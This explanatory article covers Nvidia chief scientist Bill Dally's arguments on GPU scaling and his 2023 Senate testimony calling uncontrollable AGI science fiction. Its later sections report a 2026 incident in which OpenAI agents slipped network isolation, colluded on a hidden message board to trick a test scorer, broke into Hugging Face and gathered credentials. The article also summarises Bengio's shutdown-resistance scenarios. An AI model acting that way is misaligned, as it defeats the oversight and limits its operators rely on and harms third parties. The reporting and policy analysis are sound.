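# Bill Dally and Jensen Huang of Nvidia on hardware scaling and artificial general intelligence

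## Who Bill Dally is and why he says hardware sets the pace of AI

Bill Dally is the chief scientist of Nvidia, the American company whose chips are used to train and run most AI models. Jensen Huang is its co-founder and chief executive. Dally says that computing hardware sets the pace of AI progress. He also told the US Senate in 2023 that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) is science fiction. Huang forecast in 2024 that AI might pass every human test within five years, and in 2026 he said that AGI had arrived.

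*NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In* (Lilly, 2026) reported that Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board on 12 November 2026. NVIDIA put its finance chief, Colette Kress, in charge for the interim. On 23 November the company announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him, although the board had ruled out his return six days earlier, according to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A committee of independent directors is still investigating, following reports that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. Dally is still chief scientist and senior vice president of research. *Bill Dally*, a biography on the website of the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, lists him in both roles, and neither of NVIDIA's November announcements mentions a change in its research leadership.

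The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many calculations at once. Engineers designed them to draw images for video games, but they also suit neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, because running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The numbers inside a model are its weights. Training sets the weights from data, and inference means running the finished model to get answers. A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. NUS Newsroom's *The engine behind the AI revolution* retells Dally's example of a model asked whether an apple is a fruit. The model reads all the words of the question at once, but it writes its answer one token at a time and has to read through all its weights again for each new token. The largest models have trillions of weights, and rereading them for each token is one reason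 Dally worries about latency, the delay before a result arrives, as well as how many calculations a chip does per second.

### From message routing to Nvidia Research

Dally made his name on the problem of getting many processors to work on one job without wasting time waiting for each other, which AI companies now face every day. At Caltech between 1983 and 1986, he designed the Torus Routing Chip, which carried messages between the processors of a parallel computer. His NVIDIA biography, *William Dally*, credits the chip with pioneering wormhole routing and virtual-channel flow control. In wormhole routing, the front of a message moves on to the next processor as soon as it arrives and the rest follows in small pieces, so no processor along the way has to store the whole message first. Virtual channels let several messages share one wire, so a blocked message doesn't have to hold up the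 others.

He then spent eleven years at MIT, where his group built the J-Machine, an experimental parallel computer. It had a few very low-overhead mechanisms for sending messages and synchronizing processors, on which programmers could build different styles of programming. At Stanford, from 1997, he turned to stream processing, in which long runs of data flow through small programs while intermediate values stay close to the arithmetic circuits. His group used this approach in the Imagine processor and then the Merrimac supercomputer. Merrimac "led to GPU computing", according to the biography attached to *ECE 500*, the abstract of a university talk by Dally. He chaired Stanford's computer science department from 2005 to 2009, according to Jagat Review's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Bill Dally Receives Computer Architecture’s Highest Honour* (2010).

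Merrimac's ideas reached Nvidia partly through people who moved there. Gill (2025), in *The “Secret Sauce” of Silicon Valley*, reports a keynote in which Dally described how Ian Buck developed a programming language called Brook in academia, then joined Nvidia and helped create CUDA, which lets programmers use a GPU for general calculation. Dally said that universities put the technology in a student's head, and then "we ship the student". Dally himself joined Nvidia in January 2009, after consulting for the company on a chip in 2003.

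Dally leads Nvidia Research, which works on AI, high-performance computing, graphics and networking. The group is small for a company of Nvidia's size, with roughly 175 full-time researchers in 2019, according to AIwire's *GTC 2019* (2019), and more than 300 according to the Applied Materials biography. Its value to Nvidia comes from the work that ends up in products. In late 2010 it started a project with the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, which is on the timeline in Dally's *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation* (2025), a set of slides for the US National Science Board. That project became cuDNN, a library of routines that run neural networks fast on GPUs. Nvidia has since built software for medicine, driving and physics on top of such libraries.

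Nvidia Research's circuit group later developed the link that lets the two dies in a Blackwell GPU behave as a single chip. Each die is a piece of silicon about as large as chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure. Dally's publication list shows that his colleagues had worked on such connections since at least 2013, when they described a short-range link that used 0.54 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. A link between dies that they described in 2023 used 0.19 picojoules per bit.

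### The missing ingredient

Dally set out his case about hardware in full at the National University of Singapore (NUS) on 20 May 2026. A third-party transcript, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), preserves most of the talk. He argued that modern AI needed algorithms, large datasets and powerful enough hardware. Researchers in the 1980s already had backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to a model's errors, and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Large datasets came in the 2000s, among them ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. Dally compares the algorithms and data to fuel and air, and the hardware to the spark that ignited them. In 2012, AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two Nvidia GPUs, won that year's ImageNet contest.

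Dally also concludes from this history that hardware has limited progress ever since. This is a stronger claim, and he has made it for years. In *Wide Horizons*, Nvidia's own report of a keynote to chip architects, Merritt quotes him saying that AI is "still gated by deep learning hardware", and the *ECE 500* abstract has nearly the same phrase.

The first claim holds up well for AlexNet. The main ideas were old, and the pictures were available before chips became fast enough. But the fact that the chips came last doesn't show that they mattered most. In Dally's own comparison to a fire, the spark does nothing without fuel. The claim fits today's language models less well, because they depend on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, long after GPUs had become available.

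### How ten million breaks down

Dally supports the second claim with a calculation. Between AlexNet in 2012 and a GPT model of about 2024, the number of operations needed to train a leading model grew by a factor of about 10 million. Over the same period, a single Nvidia GPU became about 5,000 times faster at this kind of work, mostly through changes in chip design and in how chips represent numbers. The remaining factor of 2,000 came from running many GPUs together.

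Suppose a training job in 2012 took two GPUs one week. A job 10 million times as large would take the same two GPUs about 190,000 years. Two GPUs, each 5,000 times faster, would finish it in 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years. With 2,000 times as many of the faster GPUs, 4,000 in all, the job would take one week again if the work divided perfectly among them.

NUS Newsroom's account of the lecture confirms the figures of 10 million and 5,000. Dally said the 10 million came "in 10 years", but his chart covered about twelve. By his own figures, a single GPU improved only about 1,000 times over ten years, so the extra chips would have to supply a factor of 10,000. The calculation that uses 2,000 works for twelve years.

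A larger difficulty is that the two numbers measure slightly different things. The 10 million figure is for training operations. Gill's report of the earlier keynote describes the thousandfold gain per chip as a gain in inference, and much of that gain comes from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers, which training tolerates less well. For training, the improvement per chip was therefore probably less than 5,000-fold, and the increase in the number of chips probably contributed more than 2,000-fold. Dally's remark that a single network now connects tens of thousands of GPUs, and in some cases hundreds of thousands, also suggests this.

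Engineers combine several methods to spread one job over so many chips. In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. After every batch, the copies exchange their weight updates so that each learns from all of the data. Data parallelism has limits, so engineers also split the model. Tensor parallelism splits a single table of weights across, say, four GPUs, each of which does a quarter of the multiplication before they combine the results. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different GPUs, each of which passes its output to the next.

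All of this depends on the links between chips, which Dally has worked on since Caltech. Nvidia packs 72 Blackwell GPUs into one cabinet to keep the electrical cables between them short enough to carry a fast signal. Its network switches add up the GPUs' results as they pass through and send back the totals, which halves the traffic. When NUS president Tan Eng Chye introduced Dally, he said that what is possible often depends on how chips are connected, not on raw computing power alone.

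By these figures, single-GPU performance roughly doubled each year over twelve years, while training demand nearly quadrupled each year. The gap may have widened since then, as the *ECE 500* abstract puts the current growth of demand at 16 times a year. If that is right, and one GPU still doubles its speed annually, developers need about eight times as many GPU hours each year as the year before. Nobody can keep that up for long, because the bill grows almost as fast. Hardware does limit AI in the sense that a company that wants to train a larger model has to get enough chips.

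### Doing more with fewer operations

However, Dally's figures count only the operations developers used and leave out any gain in how much each operation achieves. If a better algorithm reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, then 10 million times as many operations achieve what would previously have taken 100 million times as many.

Dally knows this, and he gave examples at NUS. VGG, an image network from the years after AlexNet, got its accuracy by brute force, and GoogLeNet beat it with about a tenth of the operations. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek reduced the computation in its V3 language model in two ways. V3 compresses the data used in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, so there is less to calculate. It is also a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of the model's many specialised parts.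 Dally noted that Google had used mixtures of experts in various forms for eight or ten years, but few very large language models had them. He called such savings "the history of deep learning" and said, "A lot of the efficiency gain is coming from better models."

Dally didn't say what share "a lot" amounts to, but his numbers allow a comparison. At one doubling a year, a tenfold saving like GoogLeNet's equals a little over three years of progress in single GPUs. Ordinary software tuning also helps. When Nvidia's H100 chip was new, six months of tuning the code made it two and a half to three times faster on MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests for AI systems. That is more than a year of chip progress, with no change to the hardware. These examples are hand-picked successes and can't be added up into a yearly rate, but the gains are too large to treat as minor next to those from hardware.

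The two halves of Dally's position are consistent if "gated" means only that more hardware lets developers go further with the best algorithm available. Developers seem to have used the computing that better algorithms saved to build bigger models, since demand for computing rose 10-million-fold during the same years that algorithms became more efficient. A listener may take Dally to mean that hardware accounts for most of the progress, but that is a stronger claim, and the calculation cannot establish it.

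A member of the NUS audience argued that researchers test their ideas on GPUs, so how well an idea runs on a GPU affects how good it looks, and a better algorithm that suits some other machine may never get a chance. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has named this the hardware lottery. Dally answered that Nvidia thinks it "a very good thing". The next lines of the transcript explain that people judge algorithms by how well they run on "our GPUs", write new ones to match, and then buy more GPUs. The transcript attributes these lines to the questioner, but the word "our" suggests that Dally was speaking, perhaps half in jest. He replied "Why would we want to?" when the questioner asked him to say, as an academic, whether there was a way to break the pattern.

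This is a thin reply to the objection, since he accepts that the lottery exists and explains why Nvidia profits from it. He gave a better answer earlier in the lecture, when he warned against making chips too specialised because nobody knows what the next clever algorithm will look like. A chip with one form of attention wired into it would have run DeepSeek V3 poorly. He thinks good architecture means finding instructions complex enough to be efficient but general enough for almost any application, a point that NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) also reports. His main example is matrix multiplication.

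Programmable chips make the lottery fairer, but only among algorithms that consist largely of matrix multiplication. In Dally's own research, one idea had to change to suit the hardware. In 2015 he and Song Han, then his student, showed that they could remove most of a neural network's connections without losing accuracy. Dally spent the next four or five years trying to build hardware that took advantage of this, and mostly failed, because the gaps fell in irregular places and chips work best on regular patterns. The version that Nvidia eventually put into its GPUs forces the gaps into a fixed pattern, with at most two non-zero weights in every group of four.

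## How a single GPU became 5,000 times faster, and what could come next

Nvidia's Kepler chip of 2012 could do about 4 trillion operations a second on a neural network. By Dally's figures, Blackwell can do about 20,000 trillion. Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang's Law* that IEEE Spectrum named this roughly yearly doubling Huang's law, after Jensen Huang, and that a Wall Street Journal column made the name popular. The name plays on Moore's law, which Merritt describes as a doubling of performance every two years as chips become smaller and faster.

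Smaller transistors explain very little of Huang's law. Between Kepler and Blackwell, Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre to a 4-nanometre process technology, the manufacturing generation of a chip. Dally credits this change with a threefold gain in performance per watt, although the names imply a sevenfold shrink. He told an audience in Singapore that the names are "a little bit made up" (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*). He thinks the spacing of the metal wires matters more, and it shrank by slightly less than three times.

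Dally put the gain from shorter number formats at 32 times, and gave a factor of two each to sparsity and to the second die in a Blackwell GPU. He gave no total for complex instructions, but an overall gain of 5,000 times would leave them a factor of about 13. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2023, he had broken down an earlier thousandfold gain, which ended with the Hopper chip, into the factors in the middle column (Dally, 2023, *Hardware for Deep Learning*).

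| Source of the gain | Kepler to Hopper (2023 talk) | Kepler to Blackwell (2026 talk) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13, by division |
| Process technology | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one GPU | none | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | about 5,000 |

The 2023 factors multiply to exactly 1,000, which matches the rise on his chart from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations a second. According to the table, the fivefold step from Hopper to Blackwell came from halving the length of the numbers (a factor of two), adding a second die (another two) and process technology (1.2), with almost nothing from complex instructions.

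### Shorter numbers

Kepler's designers built it for graphics and scientific computing, so it did most of its arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Neural networks can work with far fewer bits. This saves a lot of energy in multiplication, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to a quarter. In Dally's table of energy use for an old 45-nanometre process, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, close to the expected factor of 16. The energy for adding or moving numbers falls only in proportion to the number of bits.

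By this reasoning, the steps from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4 should give a gain of almost 64 times. Dally described the individual gains as 4, 4 and "almost 4", yet he counts only 32 in total. He didn't explain the difference, but a real chip has to do more than multiply. Hopper, for instance, runs 8-bit arithmetic only twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. The 32 is best read as a rough estimate of the gain from using fewer bits.

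A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Blackwell's 4-bit format, NVFP4, compensates by attaching a scale to every group of 16 numbers. The scale is an 8-bit number, so it adds half a bit to each number in the group, for a total of four and a half bits. Engineers used to apply one scale to a whole layer of a network, so a few large weights stretched the range for all the others. The numbers in a small group usually lie closer together, so the 16 available values can be spaced more tightly around them. Dally thinks this is worth about one extra bit of precision.

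The other technique is clipping. Suppose the weights run from −0.8 to 0.8 but nearly all of them lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Spreading the available values evenly over the full range wastes most of them on the outer parts, where there are few weights. Treating every weight beyond ±0.2 as if it were ±0.2 works better, because it allows small errors on most weights in exchange for large errors on a few.

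With B bits and evenly spaced values between −s and s, the average squared rounding error inside that range is s²/(3 × 4^B), according to Dally's slides. Cutting s from 0.8 to 0.2 divides this error by 16, the same reduction as adding two bits. The best cut-off is where narrowing the range further would add as much clipping error as it removed in rounding error. Dally said that good clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six on weights from typical networks.

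### Bigger instructions and fewer weights

Before a GPU calculates anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to work on. These steps use about 30 picojoules of energy, again on the 45-nanometre scale, while a single 16-bit multiply-add uses 1.5. A chip that does one multiply-add per instruction therefore spends about 20 times as much energy on preparation as on arithmetic. Dally said the overhead is about 100 times greater in a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer.

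Nvidia solved this by making each instruction do more. An early version did four multiplications and four additions at once, using 6 picojoules for the arithmetic. In 2017 the Volta generation introduced an instruction that multiplies two 4-by-4 tables of numbers and adds the result to a third. Its 64 multiplications and 64 additions take 110 picojoules, so the 30 picojoules of preparation no longer account for most of the energy used. Nvidia calls the circuits that carry out this instruction tensor cores.

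These figures roughly support the factor of 13. A single multiply-add uses 31.5 picojoules, including overhead. Inside the matrix instruction, 64 of them share 140 picojoules, or about 2.2 each. That is a 14-fold reduction in energy per operation, close to both of Dally's numbers.

Sparsity means skipping weights that are zero. To fit the two-in-four pattern that Nvidia's chips require, developers set the two smallest weights in each group of four in a trained model to zero, then train the model a little more so that the remaining weights make up for the lost ones. The chip stores only the non-zero weights and their positions. It uses the positions to pick out the matching inputs, then does an ordinary dense multiplication with half as many terms. All of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the Ampere generation can do this, but only models pruned this way benefit.

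### What the 5,000 measures

Dally's comparison uses each chip's best performance. Kepler is measured on 32-bit numbers, and Blackwell on 4-bit numbers with half the weights removed (sparsity) and two dies counted as one GPU. Dally told a questioner in Singapore that the figure is "really 2,500" because of the second die. It falls to 1,250 without sparsity, and to about 39 after also removing the gain from the change in number format.

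Which of these figures is fair depends on the user. The 1,250-fold gain per die is real for someone running a language model, as long as lower precision gives equally good answers. For someone who needs the same precision as in 2012, the gain is closer to 39-fold. That is still large, but it works out to 36 percent a year over twelve years, compared with the 100 percent a year of Huang's law.

In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman independently found the same growth of 36 percent a year when he held the number format at 16 bits. He wrote the paper for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing for AI. The exact match is partly luck, because he treats tensor cores as an additional improvement, while the figure of 39 includes them.

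A newer comparison from Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in its format, so a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300, a late version of Blackwell, has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016. Dally's charts imply a gain of more than 900 times from the P100 to Blackwell. The two figures differ mostly because Dally's charts don't weight operations by their number of bits.

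The GB300 also costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar across all AI chips sold since 2023 grew by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36 to 66. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Energy efficiency has grown at a similar pace. At the rate Rahman (2024) gives in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, it would improve by a factor of about 57 over twelve years. Data centre owners pay for both chips and electricity, so these slower trends are a better guide to the cost of AI than Huang's law.

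### Why one user can't have all that speed

The figures so far describe peak arithmetic, or arithmetic per dollar or per watt, but arithmetic seldom limits how fast a chatbot replies. The delay comes from rereading the model's weights from memory for each new token. With a single user, the chip uses each weight it fetches in just one multiplication.

In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Nvidia researchers Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated the limits this sets for idealised chips, ignoring software delays. One of their examples is Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, a chip has to read 405 gigabytes for every token. The study's baseline chip, which resembles one die of a Blackwell GPU, reads 4 terabytes a second. The model wouldn't fit into the chip's 96 gigabytes of memory, but if it did, each token would take a tenth of a second. Eight such chips sharing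 the work could generate about 80 tokens a second.

With 128 chips, the reading takes only 0.8 milliseconds, which by itself would allow more than 1,200 tokens a second, but the study calculates 743 to 776, depending on how much text the model has to keep in context. The rate is lower because the chips also have to combine their results three times in each of the model's 126 layers. The study assumes that each exchange among so many chips takes 1.5 microseconds, so the 378 exchanges add nearly 0.6 milliseconds per token. If each exchange took 0.2 microseconds, the same chips could write about 1,150 tokens a second without faster memory.

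Davies and colleagues found that when the chips serve few users, they use 1 percent or less of their capacity for matrix arithmetic, so the circuits that became thousands of times faster are almost entirely idle.

A mixture-of-experts model needs less reading because it uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. Serving many users together also helps, because one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. For a smaller Llama model with short texts, the study found that slowing each user from 2,059 tokens a second to 1,913 let the system produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. Long texts reduce this gain, because the chips also have to store and reread a separate record of each user's earlier tokens. For the 405-billion-weight model, that record takes 15.75 gigabytes per user at 64,000 tokens, or 504 gigabytes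 for 32 users.

Dally worries about this because AI agents and reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they deliver a result. He put Blackwell's speed for a single user at around 250 tokens a second and said Nvidia hoped to reach 2,500 or 5,000. That would require both faster memory and shorter communication delays. Davies and colleagues show that adding bandwidth alone soon stops helping, because those delays then take up most of the time.

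Their results suggest that the lower target is reachable but the upper one is doubtful for large models. They calculate that stacking memory on top of the processor, or holding the weights on the chip, would give 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second on long texts. They think developers will need smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms to reach 10,000.

Nvidia already has a product in Dally's target range, although it isn't a GPU. The Groq 3 LPX, which Nvidia says is in full production, is an accelerator that works alongside the company's newer Vera Rubin systems. Its compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, schedules the messages between chips in advance and overlaps them with calculation, so the chips spend less time waiting for one another. Nvidia reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second on the LPX with 100,000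 tokens of context. The test model, Gemma 4 31B, has 31 billion weights, about a thirteenth as many as the large Llama, so the result doesn't show that a frontier model could run at this speed. Groq's chips keep weights in SRAM, a fast kind of memory that takes up a lot of silicon, and SemiAnalysis points out that such machines gain speed for each user but lose total output.

Memory and communication between chips may now be improving faster than arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for both. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* used it to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

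### How many doublings are left

A member of the Singapore audience doubted that better number formats could deliver another ten-million-fold increase in the next ten years. Dally replied that if Nvidia keeps doubling performance with every GPU generation, "we'll still get there". He conceded that Nvidia has already taken the easy steps and that going below four bits will be harder than going from 32 to 16, but he saw "room for a bunch of doublings".

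The questioner's arithmetic was more accurate. Dally's chart has seven steps from Kepler to Blackwell, with an average gain of about 3.4 times each. One doubling per step would slow growth markedly, to about 50 percent a year. Even if GPU performance kept doubling every year, a developer who now trains on 100,000 GPUs would need a billion.

"A bunch of doublings" is a more modest claim and has some support, though some of the earlier sources of improvement are mostly used up. Instruction overhead is down to about 11 percent in Nvidia's current GPUs, so removing all of it would make little difference. Dally also expects smaller and smaller gains from process technology. Adding dies still works, but each one adds the cost of another large piece of silicon.

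The remaining option is to represent numbers with fewer bits. Dally said Nvidia can go "quite a bit less" than four bits, but he couldn't discuss some of its plans because they concern upcoming GPUs. He mentioned arithmetic coding, which gives common values such short codes that the average can fall below one bit per value. This would save memory and bandwidth, but a chip would presumably have to unpack the values before multiplying them.

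Dally has argued for years for logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent. If the exponent moves in quarter steps, each value is about 19 percent larger than the one before, and the rounding error stays below about 9 percent. In the comparable 4-bit floating-point format, it reaches 13 percent. To multiply two logarithmic numbers, a chip only has to add their exponents, as a slide rule adds lengths. Adding the numbers themselves is awkward because the chip has to convert them back first. Dally's method sorts the products into a few bins by the fractional part of the exponent, adds up each bin, and converts once at the end of a sum that may have 100,000 terms. He admits that the idea hasn't caught on commercially, because floating point is almost as good and engineers know it well.

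However, arithmetic used only 47 percent of the energy in one of Nvidia's experimental accelerators, and moving data used most of the rest. Even if the arithmetic had used no energy, the chip would have been less than twice as efficient. Dally therefore also works on keeping data close to where the chip uses it. By his figures, reading a 32-bit word takes 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits, 50 from a large memory elsewhere on the chip, and 640 from a separate memory chip.

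A test chip that combined several of these ideas reached 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100, a Hopper GPU. The comparison favours the test chip, which ran at its lowest voltage and used 4-bit numbers, half of them zero, while the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers. The test chip was also only 0.153 square millimetres in area. Still, the tenfold gap leaves room for efficiency to double a few times in a commercial chip.

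Several doublings wouldn't satisfy demand for training if it kept growing 16-fold a year, the rate Dally gives in his *ECE 500* abstract. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives a much lower rate of fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. It also estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If training runs now used 1 percent of the available computing power, they would use about 40 percent in two years at Dally's rate and 4 percent at Epoch AI's.

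## Dally's Senate testimony that uncontrollable AGI is science fiction

On 12 September 2023 Dally told a US Senate subcommittee that people will always decide how much power AI has. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, wanted to license companies that develop high-risk AI and set up an independent body to oversee them. The other two witnesses were Microsoft's president Brad Smith and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Dally's spoken testimony is in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). He made the argument at greater length in a written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023).

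Dally used "frontier models" to mean a coming generation of models far larger than that year's ChatGPT. Some people feared that these would turn into AGI that escapes human control. Dally called this "science fiction, not reality".

Dally argued that AI is a computer program, which developers train for tasks they choose. A model takes inputs and produces outputs, and it can affect only what its outputs are connected to. A model that answers questions might be able to explain how to fly an aircraft, but it can't take one over, because nobody has connected it to one. People make these connections, so they decide how much power a model has, and they can require human approval for any activity. Dally concluded that AI models "will never seize power by themselves".

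Dally conceded in his written testimony that frontier models may have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities", and that developers must therefore be sure a model is safe and does exactly what they want before they release it. His case for control therefore depends much less on understanding the model than on limiting what surrounds it.

Blumenthal wasn't reassured. He recalled Dally as having said that autonomous AI was science fiction, and remarked that "science fiction has a way of coming true". Dally corrected him, saying that he had meant AGI that gets out of control, and that autonomous systems such as self-driving vehicles were already in use. To keep the fiction from becoming real, he said, a person should stand between a model's output and any grievous harm it could cause. His written statement had said "never", but he now said that AI wouldn't shut down the power grid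 or make aircraft fall out of the sky "as long as" people were careful to keep this safeguard.

He also supported some licensing. He wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should" need licences, as medicine and aviation already do, but at the hearing he said only that they "could", "when necessary". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models to regulate, Dally said it depends on what happens if the model goes wrong. He said a model that chooses a medical procedure needs regulation, while one that controls a building's temperature may not. He thought governments could regulate how models are used but would struggle to regulate how they are created, because developers could train a model in another country and carry it away on a USB drive, even if it was very large.

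Smith went further. He called for licences for the most advanced models as well as for high-risk uses, and suggested that developers might have to tell an independent authority when they begin a training run. He also wanted safety brakes on any AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid or the water supply, and compared them to the circuit breaker in a house. Smith also spoke of science fiction, but he said these measures were needed to make sure that the threats remained science fiction.

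### Who knows what is connected

Dally's claim that an AI can act only through its connections is nearly true by definition. A program changes the world through its outputs, and if it finds an unexpected route, we can call that route another connection. The claim would therefore hold even in a disaster, so it can't rule one out. To do that, Dally must also assume that developers know where a model's outputs lead and keep control of those paths.

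This is much harder to guarantee because connections can be indirect. A chatbot that only writes text is connected to its readers, who have bank accounts and passwords. A program that writes code is connected to whatever that code can reach once somebody runs it.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, had made this point to the same subcommittee seven weeks before Dally appeared. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he asked what a model with superhuman programming skills could do if somebody gave it internet access and a bank account. It might copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud and pay people to do tasks. Each step goes through a connection, so the scenario is compatible with Dally's premise, but people would still have lost control.

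Bengio also explained why a model might do such things without anyone intending it. A model given a goal may resist being switched off because it can't reach the goal once it is off. He wrote that this "may sound like science fiction" but is real computer science. His scenario assumes abilities that no model had in 2023, and he argued mostly by asking whether such acts would be impossible. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely such acts are.

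Dally and Bengio agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Bengio listed the scope of an AI's actions among four things that governments can influence, and said that people play a critical part in all harm from AI. But he thought of those people as many parties making separate decisions, not all of them careful. He cited AutoGPT, which let a chatbot act on the internet without a human in the loop, as evidence that it is "fairly easy" to turn a question-answering system into one that takes action. Dally's example of a harmless model was a question-answering system. The developer of such a system may keep it away from anything dangerous, but if its weights fit on a USB drive, someone else can connect it to something that is.

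The claim that AI can do only what people train it to do has a similar weakness. Developers of modern AI reward good results rather than writing out each ability, and the model may learn ways of getting those results that nobody had in mind. Dally allows for this in his concession about unexpected capabilities.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and can use tools such as a command line. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and said that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that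 no human directed".

Three investigators examined the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, published a summary under the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

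Dally's premise holds in a narrow sense, since the agents used existing connections. OpenAI had let an internal service reach the internet so that models could install software, and the agents found a way to send their own requests through it. But OpenAI didn't know what its agents could reach. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet in late May, and the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

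Training didn't limit the agents in the way Dally described, either. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and it believes that agents in other settings picked up the habit of communicating from that training. The agents also acted without human approval. One agent paused after noting that its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

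The agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power in any larger sense. Their efforts didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get around. Greenblatt and his colleagues found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might help the group. This resembles Bengio's worry that a system will seek power as a means to some other goal, although it happened on a small scale and OpenAI was able to stop the runs.

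The agents were uncontrolled for eleven days, which is different from being uncontrollable, so the incident doesn't refute Dally's claim about AGI. But it does refute his conclusion that an AI stays where people put it and has only the power they choose to give it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar escapes, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that readers would have dismissed the events as "too on the nose" if someone had posted them as a story.

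The case also shows a gap in Dally's approach to regulation. A research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release was behind most of the attack, so a licence for deploying models in high-risk sectors wouldn't have applied to it. Under Smith's idea of reporting training runs, an authority might at least have known that the model existed.

Dally could reply that the incident supports his advice. The agents got out because OpenAI had left them a path, with no person between a skilled hacking system and the computers it could reach. Even a very clever model can't break into Hugging Face from a machine that has no way to reach it. OpenAI responded partly as Dally would have recommended, with more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. He had also warned developers in 2023 to be especially thoughtful with frontier models.

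This is a good defence of the advice, but it weakens the conclusion. People keep control only if they find every path and watch it closely, and one of the world's leading AI companies failed to do so. OpenAI doesn't think isolation is enough. It is also changing how it trains its models and using much more computing power to monitor their reasoning.

Human approval will become harder as agents get faster. In March 2026 Dally said he could see fairly large models running at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026). At the lower speed, a person would need about half an hour to read what a model writes in one second. A supervisor could read only the requests for dangerous actions, as Dally proposed, but someone or something would have to recognise them. Many of the agents' steps towards Hugging Face would have looked like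 ordinary computer work.

### Is there a chokepoint?

Dally also told the senators that governments couldn't control AI by limiting who gets the chips, because no nation, "and certainly no company", controls a chokepoint in AI development. Blumenthal had compared AI with nuclear technology, where export controls cover a few things that a weapons programme can't easily do without. In October 2022 the US government had begun to block sales to China of some high-performance chips and of equipment for making them.

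Dally answered that other companies in the United States, Asia and Europe also make chips that can run AI. He argued that if Nvidia can't sell to a customer, the customer will buy elsewhere, programmers will write their software for the other chips, and the United States will lose its lead. Smith agreed that the point was important but didn't accept it as a reason to sell. If a company loses business because it refuses to let others abuse its technology, he said, "that's the best reason in the world to lose some business".

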